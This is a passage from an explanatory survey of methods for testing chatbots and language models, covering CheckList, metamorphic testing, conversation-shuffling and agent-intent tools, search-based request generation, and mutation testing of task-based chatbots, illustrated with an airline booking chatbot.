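As a control, the team put all the pieces into one message as a list, which kept the altered wording but removed the turns. Performance was then about 95% of what it had been with the original instruction, so most of the earlier drop came from spreading the instruction over several turns, not from the rewording.

Laban and colleagues also repeated each conversation and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones. Performance at the 90th percentile fell by only about 15%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often complete the task in stages, but much less reliably. They tended to guess at missing details early, give a full answer too soon, and stick to it when later messages contradicted the guess. The airline's chatbot, for example, might pick an evening flight to Lisbon before the customer has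 mentioned mornings, and keep returning to it. Testers would never find this fault with a test set of single messages, however they reworded them.

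## Test suites that check behaviour input by input

A developer who has just updated the airline's chatbot wants to know which behaviours the update broke before customers find out. A test suite lists these failures, whereas another experiment of the kind described above would produce only another average. The suite is a collection of inputs, each with a rule for passing, that developers can rerun after every change. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such suites for language systems. The methods differ in where the inputs come from and in how they detect wrong replies, often without a labelled answer.

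### Three types of test

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea from software engineering in a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a table with three types of test as columns and, as rows, the capabilities that most language tasks need, such as vocabulary, synonyms, names, negation, the order of events, and coping with typos. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities and expect testers to add their own.

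A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple, labelled messages that checks one behaviour. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, while a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Here is one possible test of each type for a flight-booking chatbot.

| Test type | Capability | Input | The chatbot passes if |
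|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Negation | "I don't want to cancel my ticket, I want to change it" | it chooses the intent "change" |
| Invariance | Names | "Cancel my flight to Lisbon" becomes "Cancel my flight to Oslo" | it chooses the same intent both times |
| Directional expectation | Price limits | "Show me flights to Lisbon on Friday" gains "under 200 euros" | the list of flights gets no longer |

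Only the minimum functionality test needs labels. The airline could run the other two on thousands of old, unlabelled customer messages.

A tester can generate many test messages from one template. "I don't want to {cancel} my {ticket}, I want to {change} it" gives 36 messages if the tester supplies three words for {cancel}, four for {ticket} and three for {change}. CheckList's software also uses RoBERTa to suggest words for a gap, and the tester keeps the suitable ones. If a template's label is wrong, every message made from it is mislabelled.

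Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. These are not chatbots, and the versions date from 2019 and 2020, but much of the test material was messages to airlines. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services failed 90% to 100% of the time. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the result for 6% to 10% of messages.

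BERT's results show most directly how an average can hide a fault. BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 85% of the simple sentences with a negation at the end. The benchmark sentences probably contain other words that give the sentiment away, so a model can score well on them without handling the negation. Breaking the benchmark results down by feature would therefore have missed the fault, even though negation was one of the marked features.

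Some failures in the suite are less informative. BERT failed on 98% of sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", for which the expected answer was "neutral". Its training data had only positive and negative labels, so it had never learned to answer "neutral".

### What testers found with CheckList

In the first of two user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial services. The team already used public benchmarks, had built its own for problems such as negation, and had a history of fixing bugs that customers reported. The team came up with about 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20. The team found many bugs it had not known about, some in capabilities for which it already had a benchmark.

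The study shows that an experienced team can still learn something from a structured session. It doesn't report how many bugs the team found, and it had no comparison team that spent five hours testing in its usual way. Ribeiro also worked at Microsoft, though in its research division.

In the second study, eighteen people with experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, each had two hours to test a BERT model that detects whether two questions are duplicates. Six worked unaided as a control group, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template software. All eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives the average per person.

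| | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounts for most of the gain, raising the number of bugs found by 3.3 per person. The templates multiplied the examples per test by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs per person, less than the typical difference between people in the same group. Ribeiro and colleagues do report that people without templates sometimes tested the right idea but missed the bug because they had too few examples. Still, for an airline with little time, a list of things to test may be more useful than software that generates messages.

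A "bug" here is a test whose author rated its failures at least 3 out of 5 for severity. Two such tests can expose the same underlying fault, so the bug count doesn't measure the number of distinct faults. The ratings seem sound, since a person who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again and got nearly the same totals.

The control group wrote tests without guidance, and nobody spent the two hours collecting and labelling new questions from real users. The study therefore does not show whether a test suite finds failures that the same effort spent on new questions would miss.

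### What a passed suite leaves open

The commercial services passed a fairness test, because they rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral every time. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the services may still be unfair, though not unfair enough to fail such an easy test.

The same caution applies to large numbers of passes. If one template produces 198 messages, they share their grammar and most of their words. Passing them all is good evidence that a chatbot can handle that sentence pattern, but little evidence that it can handle "pls dont cancel, just move it to fri".

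A suite also becomes less informative once developers use it for repairs. The Microsoft team planned to fix its bugs in the next version of the model, but the study reports no results for that version, so it can't show whether fixing the failures in a suite improves behaviour that the suite doesn't test. The retraining experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that it does, because training on one kind of altered message helped little with another. If a developer adds failed test messages to the training data, the pass rate on the suite will probably rise faster than the chatbot improves.

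The remedy is to hold some tests back. If the airline has four templates for negation, its developers could use two for the repair and the other two to check it. They could also leave one capability out of the repair and test whether the chatbot improves on it anyway. Rerunning the ordinary test messages would show whether the repair broke anything.

### Testing without a labelled answer

CheckList's invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, which software engineers introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, set out the usual terms. The tester starts with a source input and changes it to make a follow-up input. A metamorphic relation is a rule stating how the outputs for the two inputs should relate. If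 x₁ is the source input, x₂ the follow-up and f the system, the rule for paraphrases is

if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁)

For the price limit in the flight example, the rule would be that f(x₂) contains no more flights than f(x₁). The test compares the two outputs with each other, so it doesn't require a known correct answer.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. The program must return the same result for −x as for x, so any difference proves it is faulty.

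*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that alters a language model's input and checks whether the answer changes. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. They instructed it to use only that sentence, or to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown". When LLMorph added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The tool reported a failure because extra spaces should not change the answer.

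The test did not show which answer was wrong. Under the instructions, "cirque" was wrong because the sentence gives only the place where glaciers form. Glaciers do carve cirques, though, so a person who ignored the instructions might have marked "unknown" wrong instead. A metamorphic test removes the need to label every input, but somebody still has to interpret the failures.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

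The 2025 study by Cho and colleagues is a large test of the method on language models. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and added sentences. They applied these to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, a smaller open model, all of which are well behind current models.

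The team ran about 561,000 tests. The source inputs came from labelled collections, so the team could also check whether each source answer was correct.

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation failed | 11% | 10% |

The shares are rounded averages and add up to 101%.

Source answers were wrong in 37% of cases, and the relation failed in only 10 of those 37, so the metamorphic tests passed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. The source answer was wrong about a third of the time when the relation held (27 out of 80) and about half the time when it failed (10 out of 21), so consistency is only weak evidence of correctness.

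Part of the 37% comes from the relation-naming task, where a text can support several good answers but the label lists only one. But the pattern is stronger in question answering, where source answers were wrong in 24% of cases and the relation failed in only 3 of those 24. It also holds for GPT-4, the best of the three models, with 5 failures in 26.

A model that has learned something false will usually repeat it however the question is worded. If the airline's chatbot has learned that refunds take five days when they take fourteen, it will probably give every customer the wrong figure and pass every paraphrase test. Metamorphic tests are good at finding inconsistent answers, but to find consistent mistakes the airline needs labelled messages or a person who knows the refund policy.

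In the 11% of cases where the relation failed although the source answer was correct, the answer to the follow-up was probably wrong. A test that checked only the source messages against their labels would have missed these failures. But when a change preserves the meaning, the source's label also applies to the follow-up, so testers who have labels can check both answers directly, as in the experiments on altered messages described earlier. Metamorphic relations are therefore most useful for unlabelled messages.

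### False alarms

A false alarm is a test that reports a failure when the chatbot behaved acceptably. To measure how common these are, three members of the team divided up a sample of failed tests and judged each one. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. They judged 62% of the failures genuine and the other 38% false alarms. Their paper on LLMorph adds that the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

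False alarms arose most often because the program had changed the input too much or too little. One typo generator turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and misreading such a garbled word is hardly a fault in the model. Other false alarms arose when the program compared how similar two answers were in meaning. It often failed to recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. That problem caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering.

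When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, they had to choose one of three fixed labels, and comparing their outputs caused no false alarms. A test that checks only which intent a task-based chatbot chose also compares fixed labels. An LLM-based chatbot that explains refund rules in its own words is closer to the question-answering task, so the airline can expect more false alarms when testing it.

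Whether a relation is fair can also depend on the system's output. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method by replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review, which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. If the system gives a score instead of a label, the same change may rightly raise the score, as Cho and colleagues point out with "great" and "superb".

Rerunning a failed test does not reveal whether the failure was a false alarm. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine more times. About the same share failed in all ten runs whether people had judged the failure genuine (21%) or a false alarm (23%). Among false alarms where the program had damaged the input, the share was 46%, since a model will keep misreading a word that no longer makes sense. The team concludes that randomness is not a major concern, because 62% of all failed tests failed in more than half of the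 runs. The other 38% failed in at most half, so a developer who reruns one may well see it pass.

Cho and colleagues describe the extra faults as requiring no human effort to find, but acting on them does take effort. Suppose the airline runs one metamorphic test on each of 1,000 unlabelled messages and gets the study's overall failure rate of 18%. Its staff would have 180 failures to read, of which about 112 would be genuine. Labelling all 1,000 messages would take much longer, but at the study's error rate it would reveal about 370 wrong answers, most of which the metamorphic tests would have missed.

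### Changing whole conversations

The relations so far alter one message, but customers often need to send several. A customer might ask "Is there a flight to Lisbon on Friday?", then "How much is it?", then "Can I take a dog on it?" The last two questions depend on the first. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shuffles, removes or repeats the questions in a conversation without changing their wording. It can make these changes alone or in combination.

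Such a change affects some questions but not others. If the tool removes the question about Lisbon, "How much is it?" loses its meaning, but "What is your phone number?" does not. MORTAR therefore has a language model rewrite each question so that it makes sense on its own, once using the original conversation and once using the altered one. "How old is he?" might become "How old is Alex?" in the first version and "How old is Bob?" in the second. If the two versions and their answers are similar enough, MORTAR treats the question as unchanged.

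Guo and colleagues compared MORTAR's procedure with directly asking the same language model whether the question still had the same answer. On 141 questions that people had labelled, asking directly identified 4% of those whose meaning had changed, while MORTAR's procedure identified 76%.

MORTAR then applies four relations. If the question is unchanged, the reply should match the expected answer, and replies from different altered conversations should match one another. If the question has changed, the reply should differ from the expected answer and from the replies to the unchanged versions.

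The team started from 500 conversations about short texts and tested eight models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. No comparable tool existed for whole conversations, so they adapted QAAsker and METAL, which alter single questions. The table shows averages over the eight models, and its last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | QAAsker | METAL | MORTAR |
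|---|---|---|---|
| Altered conversations | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Failures reported | 2,704 | 6,471 | 17,109 |
| Failures per conversation | 1.80 | 3.24 | 4.89 |
| Share of checks that failed | 27.6% | 26.1% | 30.0% |
| Share of sampled failures that people confirmed | 49% | 61% | 76% |
| Confirmed failures per 100 checks | 13.6 | 15.9 | 22.7 |

MORTAR reported 164% more failures than METAL, but it also ran more conversations and made more checks in each. It reported 51% more failures per conversation and only 15% more per check. Excluding false alarms, which made up a smaller share of MORTAR's reported failures, raises the per-check advantage to about 43%. This is the fairest comparison of the two tools, though it relies on a sample of 120 failures from each.

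METAL's false alarms show that an automatic change can easily spoil a question. It turned "What is a gene?" into "What is Pear a gene?", and the model sensibly replied about genes in fruit. MORTAR's false alarms came mostly from replies that were correct but longer than expected. The judges counted replies that were much too long as genuine failures, so the confirmed failures include some correct answers that were too wordy.

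Guo and colleagues present MORTAR as a way to test chatbots without labelled answers, but two of its relations, as the paper defines them, compare the reply with the expected answer from the original data. When the team switched off each relation in turn, those two accounted for 77% of all failures. An airline with no labelled conversations would have to rely on the other two relations, or compare replies with the chatbot's own earlier replies.

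GPT-5 got 5.8% of the questions wrong in the original conversations and failed 20.7% of MORTAR's checks, but the difference isn't a fall in accuracy, because a correct answer can fail a check. About 43% of GPT-5's failures came from the rule that a changed question must not receive the original answer. "Do I need a visa?" can have the same answer for Lisbon and Madrid, so a chatbot that answers both correctly would break the rule. Guo and colleagues take the high share of failures under this rule in larger models as a sign that these models handle altered context poorly. Reporting the false-alarm rate for each rule and model would show how many of the failures are real errors.

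### Testing what an agent does with a request

Some chatbots act on a request by calling other software, and making the right call matters more than giving a polite and plausible reply. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents, starting from the documentation of the functions they can call.

One example in IntenTest is a function that gives a guest access through a smart lock and takes the guest's name and the start and end times. IntenTest divides the possible values of each into classes, under three headings. The agent should carry out valid requests, refuse or warn when a request contains something impossible, and ask when a request leaves out something essential. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini failed in all three cases. For a valid request, it entered 29 February 2022, a date that doesn't exist. When a user asked for weekly guest access, which the lock didn't support,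 it granted permanent access. When a user mentioned only "tomorrow", it opened the lock for the whole day.

Tests of the airline's flight-change function could use a valid new date ("next Tuesday"), an impossible one ("30 February") or no date. Leaving out the date would test directly for the early guessing that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues saw when customers gave details bit by bit.

IntenTest writes one simple request for each class and then rewords it to make an error more likely without changing the intent. A language model discards versions that no longer express the same intent. Running an agent is slow, at roughly 5 to 26 seconds per action, so a small language model ranks the remaining versions first. It calculates how probable the correct intent is given the reworded request:

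score = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | reworded request, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the successive words, or pieces of words, in a description of the correct intent. A low score means that the small model finds the intent hard to recover, so IntenTest tries that version on the agent early. It also keeps a record of rewordings that worked, such as splitting an amount into two parts that the agent must add up, and reuses them on similar values.

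Feng and colleagues applied IntenTest to 80 functions in five domains and report that it exposed errors more often than the baselines and needed fewer queries. Unlike a set of paraphrases, the classes also show which behaviours the tests have covered. But they cover only the function's inputs, not the ways customers talk. Deciding that a request lacks something essential also takes judgement. A host who asks for access "tomorrow" may well mean the whole day, and an agent that queried every such request would be tiresome to use.

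### Searching for failing requests

Testers can't try every combination of features a request might have. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes requests to an in-car assistant by 13 features, such as the kind of venue, the price, the degree of slang, filler words, and words replaced by similar-sounding ones. These give 11,664,000 combinations. At five seconds each, testing them all would take nearly two years.

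STELLAR searches the combinations with a method modelled on evolution. It begins with 20 random combinations, has GPT-4o-mini write a request for each, sends the requests to the assistant and scores the replies. It then favours the combinations that led to the worst replies, swaps features between pairs of them, changes a few features at random, and tests the new combinations. If slangy requests for Italian restaurants go badly, the next round will contain more slang and more Italian restaurants. STELLAR discards requests that are too similar to one another to avoid counting the same failure many times.

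The team, mostly from the car maker BMW, tested an assistant that uses a public collection of venues and another that BMW developed. They compared STELLAR with random combinations and with a standard method that aims to cover every combination of four feature values. Each method had three hours, and the team averaged six runs. On average, the requests STELLAR chose failed 2.5 times as often as those from the baselines. Of the requests STELLAR chose, 24% failed when the assistant used GPT-5-Chat and 39% when it used Mistral 7B, a small open model.

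A search might find one weakness and exploit it over and over. To check for this, the team grouped all the failures by similarity and counted how many groups each method had reached. On BMW's assistant, STELLAR reached 99% of them and the baselines 95% and 96%, so STELLAR found more failures without losing variety. But the groups contain only failures that at least one of the methods found, and nobody knows how many faults the assistant had. This is why other researchers plant faults on purpose and count how many their tests catch.

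The definition of failure is also strict. A request fails if the venues match it poorly or if the reply scores below 0.75 for quality, with a weight of 0.55 for relevance, 0.30 for brevity and 0.15 for offering a next step. If the judge scores each from 0 to 1, a fully relevant reply that offers a next step but is as wordy as possible gets 0.70 and fails, though a driver who found the right restaurant might consider it a success.

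GPT-4o-mini also judged the quality of the replies. On 30 replies that ten people at BMW had rated, its F1 score was 0.71. The judge's errors matter more in a search, because the search looks for low scores, whether the reply or the judge is at fault. If the judge tends to mark down good replies to slangy requests, STELLAR will send more slangy requests. Testers should therefore have people check a sample of the failures it finds, since the judge may be less accurate on those than on ordinary replies.

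### Why more failures found doesn't mean more failures in use

STELLAR's 24% failure rate is a share of the requests that STELLAR sent, and drivers send a different mix. Like accuracy, the failure rate in use depends on how common each type of request is in real traffic. A search sends more of the types that fail often, so its failure rate rises even though the chatbot and its users stay the same.

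The failure rate in a targeted search can differ widely from the rate customers experience. Suppose one chatbot fails on 60% of requests that are both slangy and indirect, which make up 1% of traffic, and on 1% of everything else. A second fails on 8% of requests of every type. If a search directs 70% of its tests at slangy, indirect requests, the first chatbot will fail about 42% of the tests and the second 8%. In customer traffic, the first fails on about 1.6% of requests and the second on 8%. An airline that chose the chatbot with fewer failures in the search would therefore choose the one that fails its customers about five times as often.

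Random combinations avoid the bias of the search but don't solve this problem, because they include formal and slangy requests equally often, regardless of how often customers write each kind. CheckList's templates and MORTAR's shuffled conversations have the same problem, since their mix depends on what the tester or the program generates.

To estimate how often the first chatbot will fail on slangy, indirect requests, the airline needs to know how common they are. If its staff read 300 randomly chosen customer messages and found three of this kind, the true share would plausibly lie between 0.3% and 2.9%. With a failure rate of 60% on such messages, the chatbot would fail on about 20 to 175 of them in a day with 10,000 messages.

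## Studies that plant known faults to check the tests

A test suite that finds twenty faults in the airline's chatbot may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction, and the airline can't tell which without knowing the total. Software engineers avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves. They make copies of a program, put a different fault in each, and run the tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the share of mutants that the tests detect is the mutation score. Researchers adapted this method, called mutation testing, to task-based chatbots in 2024.

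### One mutant, step by step

Suppose the airline's chatbot runs on Dialogflow and asks everyone who cancels a ticket whether they want a refund or a voucher. "Refund, please" makes sense only as an answer to that question, so the developers make the "choose refund" intent available only after a cancellation. They do this with a context, a named piece of memory that the "cancel" intent sets and the "choose refund" intent requires.

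*MUTABOT* (Urrico, Clerissi and Mariani, 2024) presents MutaBot, a tool that can delete the name of that context from the "cancel" intent, as if a developer had forgotten to pass the context on. The testers then run the same tests on the original chatbot and the mutant.

| Test | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| "I need to cancel my ticket" should trigger "cancel" | Passes | Passes |
| The same message, then "Refund, please", should trigger "cancel" and then "choose refund" | Passes | Fails, because the second message gets the fallback reply |

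The two-message test detects this mutant, which a suite of single messages misses no matter how many wordings of the cancellation request it contains.

The mutation score measures the tests because the testers already know every mutant is faulty. A low score means the tests miss faults of the planted kinds. The score doesn't measure how well the original chatbot works.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect them. For example, Dialogflow uses an intent's priority to settle which of several competing intents goes first, and changing the priority has no effect if no other intent competes. Testers call these equivalent mutants. Other mutants are broken and won't run at all. Researchers leave both kinds out of the score:

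mutation score = K / (G − B − E)

where K is the number of mutants detected, G the number generated, B the number broken and E the number equivalent. For a nutrition chatbot, MutaBot generated 57 mutants, of which 25 were equivalent and none broken. The tests detected 9, so the score was 9/32, or 28%. If the researchers had kept the equivalent mutants, it would have been 16%. They identified them by hand, and a mistake could go either way. An equivalent mutant left in the count lowers the score, while a detectable mutant that somebody dismisses as equivalent raises it.

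### Which planted faults the tests missed

Urrico and colleagues built 24 kinds of change into MutaBot and applied each wherever it fitted in three Dialogflow chatbots, for appointments, home devices and nutrition. They generated the tests with Botium. A year later, Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues extended MutaBot to Rasa with 11 kinds of change (*Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, 2025) and tried it on three chatbots, for rock paper scissors, food orders and customer service. The table gives totals across the three chatbots in each study.

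| Planted fault | Detected in Dialogflow chatbots | Detected in Rasa chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as a missing intent or entity | 21 of 34 (62%) | 49 of 72 (68%) |
| Flow of the conversation, such as a missing step or context | 3 of 10 (30%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Settings of an intent, such as its priority | 18 of 43 (42%) | Not planted |
| Parameters, such as a required detail made optional | 0 of 17 | Not planted |
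| Entity values, their synonyms and reply texts | 1 of 20 (5%) | Not planted |
| All | 43 of 124 (35%) | 70 of 132 (53%) |

Botium's overall score is higher on Rasa than on Dialogflow mostly because of the choice of faults. The Rasa version of MutaBot doesn't yet plant the faults that Botium missed most often. If the Dialogflow total included only faults in structure and flow, it would be 24 of 44, or 55%. Scores also varied between chatbots, from 28% to 37% on Dialogflow and from 43% to 77% on Rasa.

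Missing intents are easy to detect because Botium can check which intent a message triggers. If the "cancel" intent is missing, a cancellation request triggers something else and the test fails. But parameter faults can leave the intent intact. If a mutant of the airline's chatbot no longer required a booking number, "I need to cancel my ticket" would still trigger "cancel". The experiments on altered messages found that chatbots lose the details of a request more often than the intent, and the generated tests are weak at detecting faults in those details.

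Clerissi and colleagues trace the missed faults to three weaknesses in Botium's tests, one of which is the test oracle. In one mutant of the rock paper scissors chatbot, MutaBot removed the entity that stores the player's choice. When the player said "Paper", the chatbot replied "You chose None", but Botium passed the test because the intent was right.

Another weakness is that the test conversations are short. MutaBot removed the step in which the food-ordering chatbot asks for an address after the customer chooses home delivery. No test continued past the choice of home delivery, so the tests missed the mutant. Botium also missed every mutant that changed when a session expires, because its tests don't check timing.

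The last weakness is that Botium takes its test messages from the chatbot's own training data, so it never tests an entity value that no training message uses. The gap is worst for the fallback intent. Developers rarely write training messages for it, so Botium rarely tests whether the chatbot recognises out-of-scope messages, which fit none of its intents.

Gómez-Abajo, Pérez-Soler and colleagues developed a separate set of planted faults at about the same time as MutaBot (*Mutation Testing for Task-Oriented Chatbots*, 2024). According to Clerissi and colleagues, their set has 19 kinds of fault, mostly deletions, and Botium detected an average of 46% of the resulting mutants in Rasa chatbots. Two teams working separately therefore found that Botium misses around half of the planted faults in Rasa chatbots, although neither percentage would hold for a different mix of faults.

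### Three ways of generating tests

Botium builds test conversations without running the chatbot. It combines users' messages from the chatbot's training data with expected replies from its list of stock replies. Two later tools build on Botium. Charm rewords the messages in Botium's tests, for example by substituting synonyms or translating a message into another language and back. CTG (Chatbot Test Generator) talks to the running chatbot. It starts from one Botium test per intent, and whenever the chatbot asks for a detail, it creates a new test for each value the chatbot should accept. It records each reply as the expected one for later runs, then deletes anything the test created, such as a calendar entry.

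In *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*, Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025) compared the three tools on seven chatbots. They ran every test 15 times on the unmodified chatbots and inspected the failures to find tests that were themselves wrong. They then planted faults with MutaBot.

| | Botium | Charm | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Correct tests | 61% | 82% | 95% |
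| Correct tests, averaged over the seven chatbots | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| Intents exercised | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| Entity values exercised | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| Mutants detected, out of 97 | 46 (47%) | 44 (45%) | 55 (57%) |

The gap between Botium's 61% and CTG's 95% depends heavily on one chatbot. Botium generated 233 of its 525 tests for a room-reservation chatbot, and 80% of those were wrong. Without that chatbot, about 93% of Botium's tests would have been correct. CTG also had the lowest share of correct tests among the three tools on two chatbots. On an appointment scheduler, 57% of its tests were correct, compared with 76% of Botium's and all of Charm's. On a weather chatbot, 60% of its tests were correct, compared with 82% of Charm's. A developer choosing a tool from the overall percentages could easily pick the wrong one for a particular chatbot.

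More tests didn't reliably detect more faults. On a shopping chatbot, Charm detected 11 of 22 mutants with 20 tests, while Botium and CTG each detected 10 with 196 tests. Rapisarda and colleagues note that many generated tests repeat each other in different words, such as "Convert 10 Pounds to Dollars" and "How much is 10 Pounds in Dollars?"

CTG detected more mutants than Botium on five of the seven chatbots and the same number on the other two, so its lead is probably real, though it amounts to nine mutants. Charm's 45% shows little about the value of rewording, because none of the seven kinds of fault in this experiment made a chatbot more sensitive to wording. Charm's altered messages are better suited to testing the original chatbots, where a reworded request might expose a real weakness, but Rapisarda and colleagues don't report how many such weaknesses Charm found.

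In this study, a correct test is one that runs reliably and makes sense as a conversation, even if the reply it expects is wrong. If the airline's chatbot gives customers the wrong refund period, CTG will record that period as the expected reply, and the test will pass until somebody corrects the mistake. Such tests can detect that an update has changed the chatbot's behaviour, but not whether the original behaviour was right.

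### How wrong and flaky tests raise false alarms

Some of the wrong tests failed because they skipped a necessary step. Botium opened one conversation with a currency converter by writing "now into Euros" without first naming an amount, and the chatbot rightly rejected the request. Other tests failed because an earlier test had left data behind. Botium and Charm also couldn't predict replies that depend on live information, such as whether an appointment slot is free.

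Exact text matching caused problems for all three tools. The room-reservation chatbot has several greetings, so a test written for a reply beginning "Hi" fails when the reply begins "Good day". Checking only the intent would avoid this false alarm, but an intent check passed the faulty reply "You chose None". Listing several acceptable replies helps with greetings but not with replies that contain live information.

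The greeting test is flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the chatbot. A test that always fails is easier to handle because it also fails before an update, so developers can discard it. A flaky test may pass before the update and fail after it, which looks like a fault the update introduced. If the airline's suite contains ten tests that each fail 10% of the time at random, about 65% of runs will produce at least one false alarm.

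Flaky tests can also inflate a mutation score, because a random failure on a mutant looks like a detection. Urrico and colleagues therefore ran each test five times on the original chatbots and discarded the unreliable ones, including 28 of the 95 tests for the home-device chatbot. Five runs can still miss tests that fail only occasionally. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs, and a 21% chance of passing the 15 runs that Rapisarda's team used. If one such test stayed in the suite and ran once on each of 100 mutants, it would fail on about ten of them by chance.

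### A larger study, planned in advance

Seven chatbots is a large sample for this field. Masserini and colleagues found that earlier experiments usually used fewer than five, often toy examples or chatbots that the researchers had built themselves. To give researchers better material, they collected 5,271 Rasa chatbots from GitHub and selected 193 for a collection called BRASATO. Each had to process data from the user, run code of its own, support English, use a current version of Rasa, and have at least one star from another GitHub user. In 2026 Masserini and colleagues applied similar criteria to 1,788 Dialogflow chatbots and kept 185 for a collection called COD.

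They also tried Botium on ten chatbots from each collection. On Rasa, it left some intents untested in seven of the ten, and in one chatbot it broke the test by cutting the value "New_Jersey" to "New". On Dialogflow, it failed to test fallback behaviour in all ten chatbots. In three of them, it also left intents untested that depended on earlier parts of the conversation, the same gap that left the delivery mutant undetected.

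Clerissi, Micucci, Masserini and Mariani plan to use these collections for a much larger study. They published its hypothesis and methods as a registered report, before they had results. They hypothesize that current tools can't comprehensively assess how task-based chatbots behave and don't reliably generate correct and robust tests. Until the study reports results, that hypothesis rests on the smaller experiments.

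The plan covers 45 chatbots, 15 each from Rasa, Dialogflow and Amazon Lex. Besides Botium, Charm and CTG, it includes two more tools, Asymob TCG and Tracer. Asymob TCG generates tests to cover as much of the chatbot's design as possible, and Tracer uses a large language model to explore the chatbot and then simulate users. The researchers will measure how many tests are correct, how much of each chatbot's conversation they cover, and how thoroughly they exercise the services behind it, such as a calendar.

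The team will also study oracles by running the tests on unchanged chatbots and on mutants, then reading the conversations to decide whether each test should have passed. This will give separate counts of false alarms and missed failures, whereas the earlier experiments mainly counted detected mutants. To study flakiness, the team will run every test five times on the same chatbot version and look for the causes of inconsistent results. Five runs often miss a test that fails only occasionally, so the study will probably underestimate how common flaky tests are.

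Only Botium works on all three platforms. Charm and CTG will run on the 15 Dialogflow chatbots and Tracer on the 15 Rasa chatbots, so the study can't compare Tracer with Charm or CTG on the same chatbot. The team will also favour chatbots with many intents, parameters and actions, which suits a test of thoroughness but may make the tools look worse than they would on a typical small chatbot.

Members of the team helped create CTG and MutaBot, so they have a stake in the outcome. Choosing the measures in advance makes it harder to pick flattering ones later. But the plan doesn't define what score would count as comprehensive, and almost any result short of a perfect score could be read as support for the hypothesis.

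### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Neither MutaBot paper compares the planted faults with faults that developers have actually made, or shows how common each kind is. Clerissi and colleagues describe the faults as realistic, and many are plausible. A developer could well swap two parameter names in a reply or forget to mark a detail as required. But Botium's tests would catch the majority of real faults if most were missing intents, and almost none if most were parameter mistakes.

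The researchers also generated the tests from a working chatbot and only then broke it, which imitates an update that goes wrong. Many real faults are already there when a developer first generates the tests. If the developers of the food-ordering chatbot had never written the step that asks for an address, Botium would have found no such step in the files and generated no test for it. CTG would have recorded the conversation without the address as the expected one. Mutation scores therefore probably overstate how well these tools find omissions in a new chatbot.

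Gaps in the training data are faults of this sort. AirlineBot misread "nix" and "axe" because its training messages for cancellations lacked such verbs, a fault that nobody had planted. MutaBot has no operation that removes only some of an intent's training messages. Its closest operation replaces a synonym for an entity value with random text, so a chatbot might still recognise "Lisbon" but not "Lisboa". Botium detected 1 in 20 of the faults in the group that includes this operation. A test suite could therefore detect every mutant that MutaBot produces and still contain no message like "pls scrap my tkt".

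Clerissi and colleagues found one real fault in the Rasa experiment while checking for equivalent mutants. The original food-ordering chatbot contained a faulty action that never ran, so mutants of that action behaved just like the original. A collection of such natural faults would allow a direct comparison with planted ones. The chatbots in BRASATO and COD come from public repositories, many of which should record past repairs. Researchers could restore the version before each repair, generate tests from it, and count how many of the faults the tests find.

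## Evidence from real users and deployed chatbots

When researchers alter messages or plant faults, they choose which problems a chatbot faces. Logs from live chatbots and studies with human participants record the problems that arise when people use one. In most of these studies, chatbots do worse than their clean scores suggest. Untidy wording is one cause, but real users also ask for things the chatbot doesn't offer, leave out details and misread replies.

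### First messages to three live chatbots

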